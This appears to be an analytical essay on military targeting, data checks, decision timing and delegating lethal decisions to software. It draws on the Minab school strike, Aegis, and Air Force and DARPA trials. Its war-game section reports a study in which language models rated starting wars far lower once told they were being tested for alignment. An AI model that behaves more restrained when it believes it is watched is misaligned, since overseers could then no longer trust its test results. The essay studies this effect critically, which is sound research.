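Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Central Command received the findings in April. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual final stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace it, while one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. CNN's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the details, although other commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used them.

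In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. Outside lawyers have had to work from the available evidence, as Amann and Dannenbaum did in mid-November in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026).

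In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in its strikes at Minab and, the same day, on the town of Lamerd. According to the mission, American forces did not take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times notes that the finding is not binding but that courts could use it later.

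The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. In a letter of 8 October, the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026) complained that the Pentagon had still not publicly acknowledged responsibility.

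Lawyers may disagree most about what the people involved had in mind. The Asser Institute considers the failure to take precautions so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. The reported confidence in the site's military label is evidence against this, because an officer who is sure that a building is a naval facility does not think he is risking a school. However, the alerts support the Institute's view, at least for commanders who saw them and knew how old the information was. The answer may differ between the analyst who prepared the target and the commander who approved it, and the public accounts do not show who saw which warning.

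### Five checks on data

A commander can ask five things about the data behind a confidence figure, and software can answer part of each.

| Check | What a system could measure | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: do the data include what the decision depends on? | How much of the area has recent pictures; how many training examples exist for each object and terrain | Facts that nobody thought to collect |
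| Age: how old are they? | Time since the last picture or verification | Whether the site has changed since |
| Source: where did they come from? | Which sensor, agency or person supplied them, and its past accuracy | Whether the source is right this time |
| Independence: do the reports have separate origins? | Whether they go back to the same picture or record | Whether the people behind them share an assumption |
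| Evidence against: has anyone looked for it? | Which searches someone ran, and what they found | Whether finding nothing means there was nothing to find |

Combat data are scarce because wars are rare, and an enemy changes its equipment and habits between wars. The data are also skewed, because an army can examine the wreck of a vehicle it destroyed and learn what it was, but it seldom learns the identity of one it let pass. Its records therefore contain few examples of missed threats for software to learn from.

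Accuracy also depends on location. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, relaying what officials told Bloomberg, reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. Although the software was trained largely on deserts, a desert after a sandstorm may look nothing like the training pictures.

The data on Minab would have scored well on satellite coverage, since the playground was in the pictures, but the database was missing the analyst's remarks.

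Aydogan reports that American staff updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That is reasonable if the worry is that a target will have moved, but a school can take over a building, making old records of its use wrong.

The date on a record can also mislead. Analysts looked at the Minab building several times after 2019, so a "last reviewed" date might have been fairly recent even though the label was wrong. It is more useful to record when somebody last confirmed what the building was for. The June report cites the New York Times as saying that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the painted walls and playground markings had appeared, and newer pictures might not have been necessary to correct the label.

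**Source.** A source's past accuracy is useful for judging, say, a paid informant who has been wrong half the time, but it would have helped little at Minab. The outdated data behind the target coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). A check on the source would probably have rated the agency highly. The label had also been right when the building was part of the base.

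Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike. The New Indian Express reports that at Minab, confidence in the military label stayed high throughout these reviews. If each reviewer started from the same database entry, the reviews were not independent, and their agreement added little evidence beyond the entry itself. There was a human in the loop, but none of the people who approved the strike supplied the missing fact.

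Software can trace several reports back to one record, but it cannot easily detect that an imagery specialist mistook a school's assembly rows for a parade ground after reading the label "naval facility". A force could guard against this by giving one analyst the pictures without the label and asking what the building is.

**Evidence against the target.** Staff building a case for a strike look for signs that a site is military. At Minab they could find plenty because there was a base next door. To find the school, someone had to ask what else the building might be. Reuters did that using satellite pictures, the school's website and a business listing. An empty result would have been harder to interpret, because a village school may have no website and a family sheltering in an abandoned barracks will not appear in any listing.

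### Where an automatic stop would have worked

An automatic stop would block a target until somebody supplied a particular piece of information. The check on source would not have triggered a stop at Minab. A check on independence might have shown that all the approvals went back to one entry, but it would probably have shown the same for many other targets on the list, so it would not have singled out the school.

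The age check came closest, because the alerts already existed. They failed because commanders could set them aside. A real stop would have locked the target until someone confirmed the building's current use, and perhaps let only a named officer outside the planning staff override the lock. So much of the intelligence was more than ten years old that the lock would have delayed a large part of the opening attack. The military began updating several thousand targets in North Korea in 2017, and the work took more than a year. Commanders who had to deliver over 1,000 targets within days would have had a strong reason to override the locks in bulk.

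A stop based on the 2019 remarks would have affected far fewer targets. It would have needed a link between the analyst's tool and the targeting database, coordinates to match the remarks to the building, and a rule that an unanswered remark blocks a strike. A remark that the building had changed would have been enough to make someone look, even without proof that it was a school.

The search for contrary evidence could have worked even if no analyst had noticed anything. Some targeting experts suggest that software could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. For Minab, the software would have needed public map data on a classified network, the ability to read Persian, and a separate search for each building. The explosions lay along a line about 325 metres long, so a search of the whole compound would have flagged the military buildings too,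 and planners might have dismissed the result, thinking it referred only to the school next door.

An enemy could also exploit public listings by registering a barracks as a school. This would protect the barracks if the software removed every target listed as a school. If the software sent such targets to an analyst instead, the analyst would have to spend some time checking the barracks, but might discover the deception from a recent picture.

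For Minab, it would probably have been best to combine the two checks, so that an old record triggered a search and the target stayed locked until a person had dealt with the result. Checking one building against existing pictures and listings might take minutes, so the force could have done it for most of the list without the year of work the North Korean targets needed.

Palantir gave Maven similar features after the strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new features recheck the intelligence behind each target for reasons to rule it out and for errors that human reviewers missed. The person said the features had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether a flag blocks the strike. If commanders can dismiss the flag, as they dismissed the alerts in February, a correct warning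 may again make no difference.

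## Acting now or waiting for more information

Whether to wait depends on how much the next piece of information could improve the decision and on what may happen before it arrives. Checking the school at Minab might have taken minutes, and the building could not move. A launcher on a road may drive off in that time, and a missile heading for a ship leaves almost no time for checks.

### What another look is worth

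After two independent positive reports, the vehicle the drone is following has an 88% chance of being a launcher. A commander who considers a wrongful strike 20 times as bad as a missed threat needs a 95% chance to justify striking, so for now the drone should hold fire. Suppose it could take a third independent look before the commander decides.

At odds of 361 to 49, 410 vehicles that the software has flagged twice would include 361 launchers and 49 other vehicles. A third look would flag 95% of the launchers (343) and 5% of the others (2.45 on average).

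| Choice | Launchers missed | Wrongful strikes | Total cost | Cost per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0 | 49 | 980 | 2.39 |
| Hold fire | 361 | 0 | 361 | 0.88 |
| Look again, attack only if flagged | 18 | 2.45 | 67 | 0.16 |

Without a third look, the commander's best option is to hold fire, with a loss of 0.88. Looking again reduces the loss to 0.16. The difference, 0.72, is the value of information.

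Suppose the vehicle has a 30% chance of disappearing into a tunnel before the third look. The look is then worth 70% of 0.72, or 0.50. It is still worth taking, because the drone would not have attacked without it, and waiting uses only time the drone could have spent on other vehicles.

Delay is more dangerous when the drone would otherwise attack. If a launcher could be about to fire on a city, M rises to 40 and the threshold falls to 33%, so 88% is enough to attack. An instant third look would still be worth 0.51, because it would spare most of the 49 other vehicles. But if a launcher has more than about a 1.5% chance of firing during the look, the drone should attack at once.

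If M were 400, the third look would be worthless even if it took no time, because the drone would attack whatever the result. The threshold would be 5%, and a vehicle that the software did not flag would still have a 28% chance of being a launcher. On the ordinary road, a third look would also be worthless if the same camera took the picture and the software again flagged half of the 49 other vehicles. The drone would hold fire either way, since a positive result would raise the probability only to 93%.

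### Wald's stopping rule

The drone may be able to take many looks, and then it needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed gathering evidence until it is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand what risk of each wrong choice is affordable. For the drone, the steps could be:

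1. The commander accepts attacking 0.1% of the other vehicles (α) and letting 2% of the launchers go (β).
2. Engineers set an upper limit of (1 − β)/α, which is 0.98/0.001 = 980, and a lower limit of β/(1 − α), which is about 1/50.
3. The software starts at 1, multiplies by 19 each time it flags the vehicle, and divides by 19 each time it does not.
4. The drone attacks at 980 or above, lets the vehicle go at 1/50 or below, and otherwise looks again.

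The running figure is how many times more likely the evidence would be if it came from a launcher rather than another vehicle. If the drone stops only when the figure reaches 980, a launcher must be about 980 times as likely as another vehicle to reach that limit. The share of launchers that reach it is 1 − β and the share of other vehicles is α, so the upper limit is about (1 − β)/α.

These error rates suit this road, where one vehicle in 50 is a launcher. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher start at 1 to 49. Evidence that reaches the upper limit multiplies those odds by 980, giving 20 to 1, which meets the commander's threshold of 95%. If only one vehicle in 1,000 were a launcher, the same limit would permit an attack at about even odds.

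The drone attacks once flags outnumber failures to flag by three, and gives up once the failures lead by two. It needs 3.3 looks on average for a launcher and 2.2 for another vehicle. A plan with a fixed number of looks would need four at every vehicle to meet the same two error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) gives precise bounds on the reduction in observations for a simplified, continuous version of the problem.

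*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, sets the test up for independent observations and two possible explanations. A lorry under a tarpaulin that the software flags half the time fits neither explanation, so the proof does not cover it. The drone would look at the lorry six times on average, and in 40% of cases it would then attack.

The enemy can also react to being watched. A launcher's crew that notices the drone circling can move, put out a decoy or fire, so watching the launcher may change what the drone observes later.

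A deadline causes a different problem because it may arrive before the test ends. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the test is certain to end, but the number of observations varies and has no fixed maximum. If the drone has fuel for only two looks, both may be positive and still leave the figure at 361, short of the limit. The commander must then use the action threshold to decide on the evidence she has. Before the deadline, she may reasonably keep looking even above that threshold, as in the city example if the look were instant.

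### The seconds available to a ship

A ship's crew can estimate the deadline for responding to a missile attack. The Earth's curve hides a low missile until it is close. A radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√h + √m) kilometres, where h and m are the heights of the radar and the missile above the sea, in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5 metres, that distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 850 metres per second covers it in about 32 seconds, and one travelling at 300 metres per second takes about 92.

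Most of that time is not available to a person. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, its interceptors average 1,000 metres per second, and detecting the missile, establishing its track and preparing the launch take 8 seconds. These figures are invented, and real ones vary by ship and are often secret.

| Seconds after the missile comes into view | Missile at 850 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
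|---|---|---|
| It hits the ship | 32 | 92 |
| It comes within 5 km | 27 | 75 |
| Latest moment to launch one interceptor | 22 | 70 |
| **Time left for a person, after the 8 seconds** | 14 | 62 |
| **Time left if the ship wants a second shot** | under 1 | 53 |

The last row allows two seconds to see whether the first interceptor has missed before firing a second. To leave time for this, the first interceptor must meet the fast missile about 11 kilometres out, so it has to launch much earlier. A captain who insists on approving the launch against a fast missile therefore gives up the second shot. If four such missiles arrive together, the 14 seconds must be divided among them, leaving 3.5 seconds for each.

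It is uncertain whether 14 seconds is enough. ARI, an American advocacy group, says that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness keeps improving until about 7 seconds. Its main source is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who were looking at a road rather than a radar display. ARI also argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes hardly matters when a whole engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, as it did when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in Iraq in 2003.

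### Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry to shoot down missiles that have got past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess the kill, by itself. If it opened fire at 2 kilometres, a missile travelling at 850 metres per second would be just over two seconds away, which is too little time for anyone to usefully approve the shot. The crew makes the decision earlier, when it puts the gun into automatic mode on the captain's authority.

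Aegis, the larger American system, links a ship's main radar to its missile launchers. *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander (Montgomery, 2019), describes the "doctrine statements" that operators load before deployment. These are if-then rules about range, height, speed, course and the reply to an electronic request for identification. For example, a rule might classify an object as a hostile missile if it is below 30 metres, is closing at over 250 metres per second and gives no friendly reply. The crew should revise the rules when the ship enters a new area.

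Aegis can go from detection to launch without anyone intervening if its rules allow it. The US Navy normally puts a person between those steps, and a keyed switch can disable the launchers. Officers told Montgomery that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer. They also distrusted the automatic mode, partly because they didn't fully understand how the rules interacted and partly because coasts and turbulent air can make radar register objects that aren't there.

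Montgomery thinks this caution could lose a ship. Her paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea under attack by missiles flying at three times the speed of sound. The ship has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. But a radar 20 metres up could detect such a missile about 27 seconds before impact even if it flew only 5 metres above the sea, and earlier if it flew higher. The crew therefore loses most of its time before the alarm sounds, when no one could yet approve or refuse a response.

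Missile defence suits delegation partly because it must be fast. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, calls the rapid response to missiles a generally accepted necessity. A ship on open sea also has few bystanders around it, which is why CNA's *INCORPORATING AUTONOMY INTO WARFIGHTING* counts missile defence there among the lower-risk uses of autonomous weapons. Finally, altitude and speed can be strong evidence that an object is a missile, because almost nothing civilian flies 5 metres above the water at 850 metres per second.

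These advantages weaken as the rules cover more kinds of targets. Breaking Defense points out that Aegis in automatic mode could also shoot down manned aircraft. A rule that covers high, slower targets near an airliner's route needs far more certainty than one for missiles just above the waves, and the crew usually has more time to get it.

### Deadlines set by the enemy and by the plan

The missile will arrive in 32 seconds however many officers the ship has, but American planners chose the tempo of their strikes on Iran. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That assumes one decision at a time; twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each decision, and spreading the same targets over two days would double that.

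If a commander says there is no time to check targets, it matters who set the deadline, because planners can remove a limit they created themselves. They can add people or take poorly checked targets off the first day's list. A surprise opening attack can have military value because the enemy may disperse its forces afterwards. This matters much more for aircraft and mobile launchers than for buildings, so the plan could have treated the two kinds of target separately.

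Sometimes the attacker's own organisation also causes the delay. Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to release autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels. If a request takes 15 minutes to pass up through three headquarters and an officer who understands it takes one minute to review it, moving the decision down to that officer saves more time than automating it.

The enemy's movements may limit how long an officer has to decide, but that is not a reason to attack. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful, but he is in talks with a group that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would probably end them. Another hour of drone video would not tell the officer how valuable the talks are, and she may have to let him go because of what she already knows about them.

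### The argument from speed

Supporters of delegation often argue that a faster opponent will leave no choice. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, software can shorten every step except a person's decision, so an enemy that lets machines decide would act far faster. In the piece's words, insisting on full human control "guarantees we lose before we can control anything". Frank Kendall made a more conditional argument when he was the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the Obama administration, Breaking Defense reports. He said the United States might have to take people out of its weapons control systems if adversaries did.

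The missile attack shows that the argument is sometimes right. Whether it holds in other cases depends partly on whether approval is the slow step. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to locate an enemy gun, 20 to pass on its position, 20 to approve the attack and 130 for the weapon to arrive. Removing the approval shortens the sequence by less than 9%. If better equipment later cut the other steps to 20 seconds in total, approval would take half the total time and the case for delegation would be much stronger. ARI quotes an earlier assessment that in many applications a person could authorise targets without much delay.

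A faster opponent also doesn't require a force to make every decision faster. If enemy software can choose a hundred targets a minute, the force may need to hide, move or intercept faster, but that doesn't mean it must spend less time deciding whether a particular building is a school. The argument for matching an opponent's speed is strongest when both sides are racing for the same result, such as hitting the other's guns before they fire or move.

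A faster weapon can also make more mistakes before anyone stops it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 study by Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until someone corrects it. If a faulty weapon attacks every two seconds and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, it makes about 15 wrongful strikes. A weapon that needs approval for each strike can make only one before someone has another chance to stop it.

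In a crisis, the first wrongful strike may be enough to start a war. The other side's automatic weapons might also return fire before either government learned of the mistake. As an invented example, suppose two fleets face each other for 90 days and each has a 0.1% chance per day of firing on the other by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 16%. If people caught nine in ten of the errors, it would fall below 2%.

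If both fleets delegate, neither gains a lasting advantage in speed and both have less time to correct an error. One fleet cannot safely solve this by refusing to defend itself, but it can automate the interception of missiles and let people decide whether to attack the ships that launched them. A missile fired at a crewed ship will probably kill someone, while an interceptor that explodes over empty sea is unlikely to. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American policymakers to use autonomous systems to gather intelligence in a blockade of Taiwan, but to keep most autonomous weapons out of it because of the risk of escalation, except perhaps for advanced mines.

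### Ways to buy time

The ship's 32 seconds depend on where its radar is. With a sufficiently powerful radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the same formula gives a distance of about 235 kilometres and a warning time of over four and a half minutes. The ship could also stay farther from the enemy coast, turn away, or use jamming and decoys to divert the missile. These measures can help human judgement more than a faster approval screen can, but aircraft need fuel and crews, and a ship that stays farther away may fail in its mission.

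A warning can provide information as well as gain time. If a small boat approaches a warship at 15 metres per second from 3 kilometres away, the crew has 200 seconds before it arrives. A radio call and a siren may make a fisherman turn away, and a boat that keeps coming is more likely to be hostile, though its radio may be broken. An attacker could also pretend to comply. Warning the missile launcher's crew would make no sense, because they would drive off.

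A force can act before it is sure if it can reverse the action. Suppose security software suspects that an intruder controls an office computer. Disconnecting a healthy machine loses an hour of work, and leaving an intruder connected does as much harm as losing 20 hours. Disconnecting therefore does less expected harm whenever the probability of an intruder is above 1/21, or about 5%, so the software can disconnect the machine at once and an analyst can restore it later. The Cipher Brief calls for rules that distinguish such cases from lethal strikes. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

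Whether an act is reversible depends on what it affects. Disconnecting an air-defence computer during a raid may be disastrous even if someone reconnects it ten minutes later. An enemy who learned the 5% threshold could also trigger false alarms to shut down a whole network.

Preparations for an attack can be harder to reverse than they look. After the Tornado accident, the US Army kept its Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to take another step before they fired. ARI describes how a tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them and leave the decision to fire open. The change triggered an automatic engagement, and the battery shot down another friendly aircraft. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

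### Powell's 40–70% rule

Colin Powell, the American general who later became secretary of state, advised leaders to act once they had between 40% and 70% of the information they wanted. With less than 40% they would be guessing, and by the time they had over 70% the opportunity might have passed. This is sensible advice for someone who keeps delaying a decision to gather more information.

As a standard for delegation, the 40–70% range doesn't account for how bad it is to act wrongly or to hold back wrongly. If the range is read as a probability of being right, it fits a decision only when wrongly acting is between about two-thirds and 2.3 times as bad as wrongly holding back. It therefore fits neither the ship on open sea (2%) nor the drone over the road (95%).

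If the figure means a share of the available information, it is unclear what total to measure it against. The officers planning the Minab strike had many records about the site, but they had no way to count the one they were missing. The rule also doesn't account for how long the next report will take or whether it could change the decision.

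## Whether the machine decides better than a person

A commander deciding whether to delegate attack decisions to software needs to know the error rate of the officer it would replace as well as the software's own. Suppose the software mistakenly hits a civilian bus once in every 100 attacks. Using it would save lives if the officer makes that mistake three times in 100 attacks, but would kill more people if she makes it only once in 1,000. Researchers have rarely measured the two error rates side by side.

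### The terms of a fair comparison

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller propose a method for comparing soldiers and autonomous weapons on one rule of war at a time. Researchers would list the mental tasks the rule requires, measure how well current weapons and soldiers do each task, estimate how far each could improve, and work out in which situations one does better. For example, to spare a lorry full of building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate, a soldier or a machine has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building materials and not ammunition. Trabucco and Heller say that nobody has yet made such a comparison systematically.

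A fair test of whether software or a human operator judges better gives both the same information. If the software receives the full sensor data and the operator sees only a compressed video, the result partly measures the video link. But a real operator may also have information the software lacks. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint may have just spoken to the driver. To find out which should make the decision, researchers would need a second test in which the software and the operator each use whatever information they would have in practice.

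A test comparing a machine with a person should give each the time the real situation allows. An operator with 20 seconds per target will make more mistakes than one with five minutes, and if she has only 20 seconds because the software produces targets so quickly, the software causes some of her mistakes. The person tested should be the one who would otherwise make the decision. Performing better than an exhausted recruit doesn't justify using software to replace a rested intelligence officer, but if the recruit would otherwise decide, the software doesn't have to perform better than the officer.

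The drone's software and a human operator can be equally accurate but make different errors. On the road where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the software misses one launcher and wrongly flags 49 other vehicles. An operator might miss ten launchers and wrongly flag 40 others. Each makes 50 errors, so both are 95% accurate. The harm scores below assume that the drone attacks every flagged vehicle. A wrongful strike counts as 20, and a missed launcher counts as 1 on an ordinary day or 40 when it could be about to fire on a city.

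| | Launchers missed | Others attacked | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost when a city is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 49 | 981 | 1,020 |
| Operator | 10 | 40 | 810 | 1,200 |

The operator is the better choice on an ordinary day and the software is better when a city is at risk.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 100 operators at separate posts each judge one civilian lorry a day, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a launcher. On a typical day about five are wrong, and more than 15 are wrong less than once in 10,000 days. Now suppose an army replaces them with 100 copies of one program that makes this mistake only when a lorry has a certain kind of tarpaulin, and that all the lorries have it on 5% of days. The average is still five errors a day, but the errors all fall on one day in 20, when every copy is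 wrong and the army could destroy all 100 lorries.

People's errors cluster too, because soldiers share training, rumours and, in the case of Minab, a database entry. Engineers who find a fault in a machine can correct it in every copy at once, while an army has to retrain its operators one by one. A tester should look for conditions that would make every copy fail together, and report results from the worst day along with the average.

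### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software and military staff worked on the same planning problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the Air Force said after the first experiment that software had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

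In DASH-2, six companies and an Air Force team had only two weeks to watch crews match aircraft and weapons to targets and to build tools to help them. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times faster per plan. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the project, said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

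Claude did not say how many of the ten plans failed, or whether all three of the staff's plans were sound, so it is hard to judge how useful the speed was. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. She could stop at the first good one, but a mistake about cloud is harder to spot than an absurd one. The War Zone also reports that the contest was between crews working alone and crews working with software, so the eight seconds is how long the algorithm took, not how long a crew took to decide.

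In DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software reached 97%, and that the tools could produce plans in under a minute. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

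The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its account does not explain what made a plan viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. It also omits the number of people, scenarios and plans, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap might be due to chance.

The 97% is the score of one company's tool, the best of those tested, and the Air Force gave no scores for the others. Picking the highest score after the test makes the group look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average by luck alone. The 48% appears to cover all the human plans, so the Air Force compared the best machine with people in general. The best human team may have scored far above 48%.

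Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The Air Force deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The human planners also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts for its software, which nobody appears to have done for the people.

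Some of the software's advantage would carry over to a war, because the best tools, unlike people, did not forget what they had read once the pressure rose. DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that software with well-prepared data can plan better than overloaded staff on an unfamiliar problem, but much weaker evidence that it can do so against experienced staff on a familiar one. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in his team's model of planning.

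A viable plan can also have the wrong target. A plan to hit the school at Minab could have passed a viability test, because the missiles had the range and reached the building.

### Recognising targets

The drone's task of telling launchers from lorries is easier to score, but much of the published evidence covers only the machine's performance. Trabucco and Heller cite a commercial security system that identified the type of weapon a person was carrying through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. They give no score for human guards at the same door, and a doorway is much easier to watch than a battlefield. The figure is also several years old, so it is a poor guide to current software. Maven's 60% score in tests would help decide whether to delegate only if it were compared with the score of analysts who had the same pictures and the same time.

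As evidence of human error, Trabucco and Heller point to friendly fire. American forces destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. That share depends on how many vehicles the Iraqis destroyed, so it is not an error rate. If the Iraqis had destroyed 80 instead of eight, the same 27 mistakes would have made up 25% of the losses. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of times gunners looked at a friendly vehicle and correctly held fire, which armies seldom record.

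In another of their cases, American soldiers in Afghanistan watched women and girls cutting grass with sickles, in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers saw no headscarves, because the women were using them to carry the grass, and assumed the group were men. They also mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all between six and 17 years old. Software might have recognised the sickles, and it would not have expected an attack out of fear. But if it had learned from its training pictures to identify women by their headscarves, it would also have mistaken the group for men.

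### Language models in war games

In a 2024 experiment, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and American national security experts the same simulated confrontation between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models in simulated nuclear crises, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

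That result is now mostly of historical interest because developers have replaced those models several times. It also doesn't show whether the models or the experts decided better. The experts' choices provide a point of comparison, but no one knows whether their restraint would have ended the crisis or encouraged the other side.

Models also differ, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier tournament in which models made nearly 32,000 choices in a game where two players repeatedly cooperate or betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. An army that found one model more cautious than its officers would have to repeat the test if it switched to another supplier's model.

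A newer experiment suggests that even a good test score may not predict behaviour outside the test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of five factors, each either high or low: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every combination ten times, then did the same with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

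The added sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. For one version of Gemini, it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of them afterward. Chupilkin found that this change came mainly from models giving less weight to success and to support at home. The relative weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly rise.

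No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether models are more willing to go to war than leaders are. The sentence was also unusually blunt, and asking for one number is very different from asking for a real decision. The effect still matters for any comparison of models with people, because an army could find a model more restrained than its officers in an obvious test, then deploy it and get less restrained decisions. People also behave better when observed, so a fair comparison would vary how obvious the test is for both models and people and check whose decisions change.

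### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Sometimes experts disagree about a decision and the outcome doesn't show who was right. For example, a medic may have to choose between two wounded people, one of whom attacked the other. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studies such choices in battlefield triage through its In the Moment programme. Engineers often judge an autonomous system by its error rate, but the programme's test is whether a person would be willing to delegate a difficult decision to it (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

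The American trials worked roughly like this:

1. A medic answered a set of triage scenarios. Her choices showed how strongly she favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation (merit focus) or who belonged to her own unit (affiliation focus). They also showed how much she protected her own safety, and whether she would leave a patient to search for others.
2. Researchers set a language model to match one profile close to hers and another far from it. They also used a baseline model that they had not adjusted.
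3. The medic read the decisions each one made and rated how much she trusted it. She also had to choose between them for delegation.
4. Researchers calculated an alignment score from the relationship between the medic's own answers and the decisions she had read, and checked whether it predicted her trust and her choice.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes how to build such scenarios. Each answer is labeled high or low in an attribute, such as risk aversion, and most scenarios test one attribute at a time. The adjustment can change who gets treated first. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The baseline model treats the thief first because of his injuries. A model set to high "moral desert" starts with the other person, and the stated reason is that person's greater moral merit.

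In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The aligned models matched their targets better than the baseline on all four attributes. Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned model or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

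*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes related trials that British researchers ran in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Medics first answered scenarios on a desktop computer and then treated simulated casualties in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, which kept their opinion of machines from affecting their opinion of the decisions. The account gives no results.

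Participants chose between two machines, so the 85% figure measures which one they preferred, not whether they would rather have decided themselves. The British design comes closer to testing this, but a medic who thinks she is delegating to an experienced colleague may assume a competence that the software lacks.

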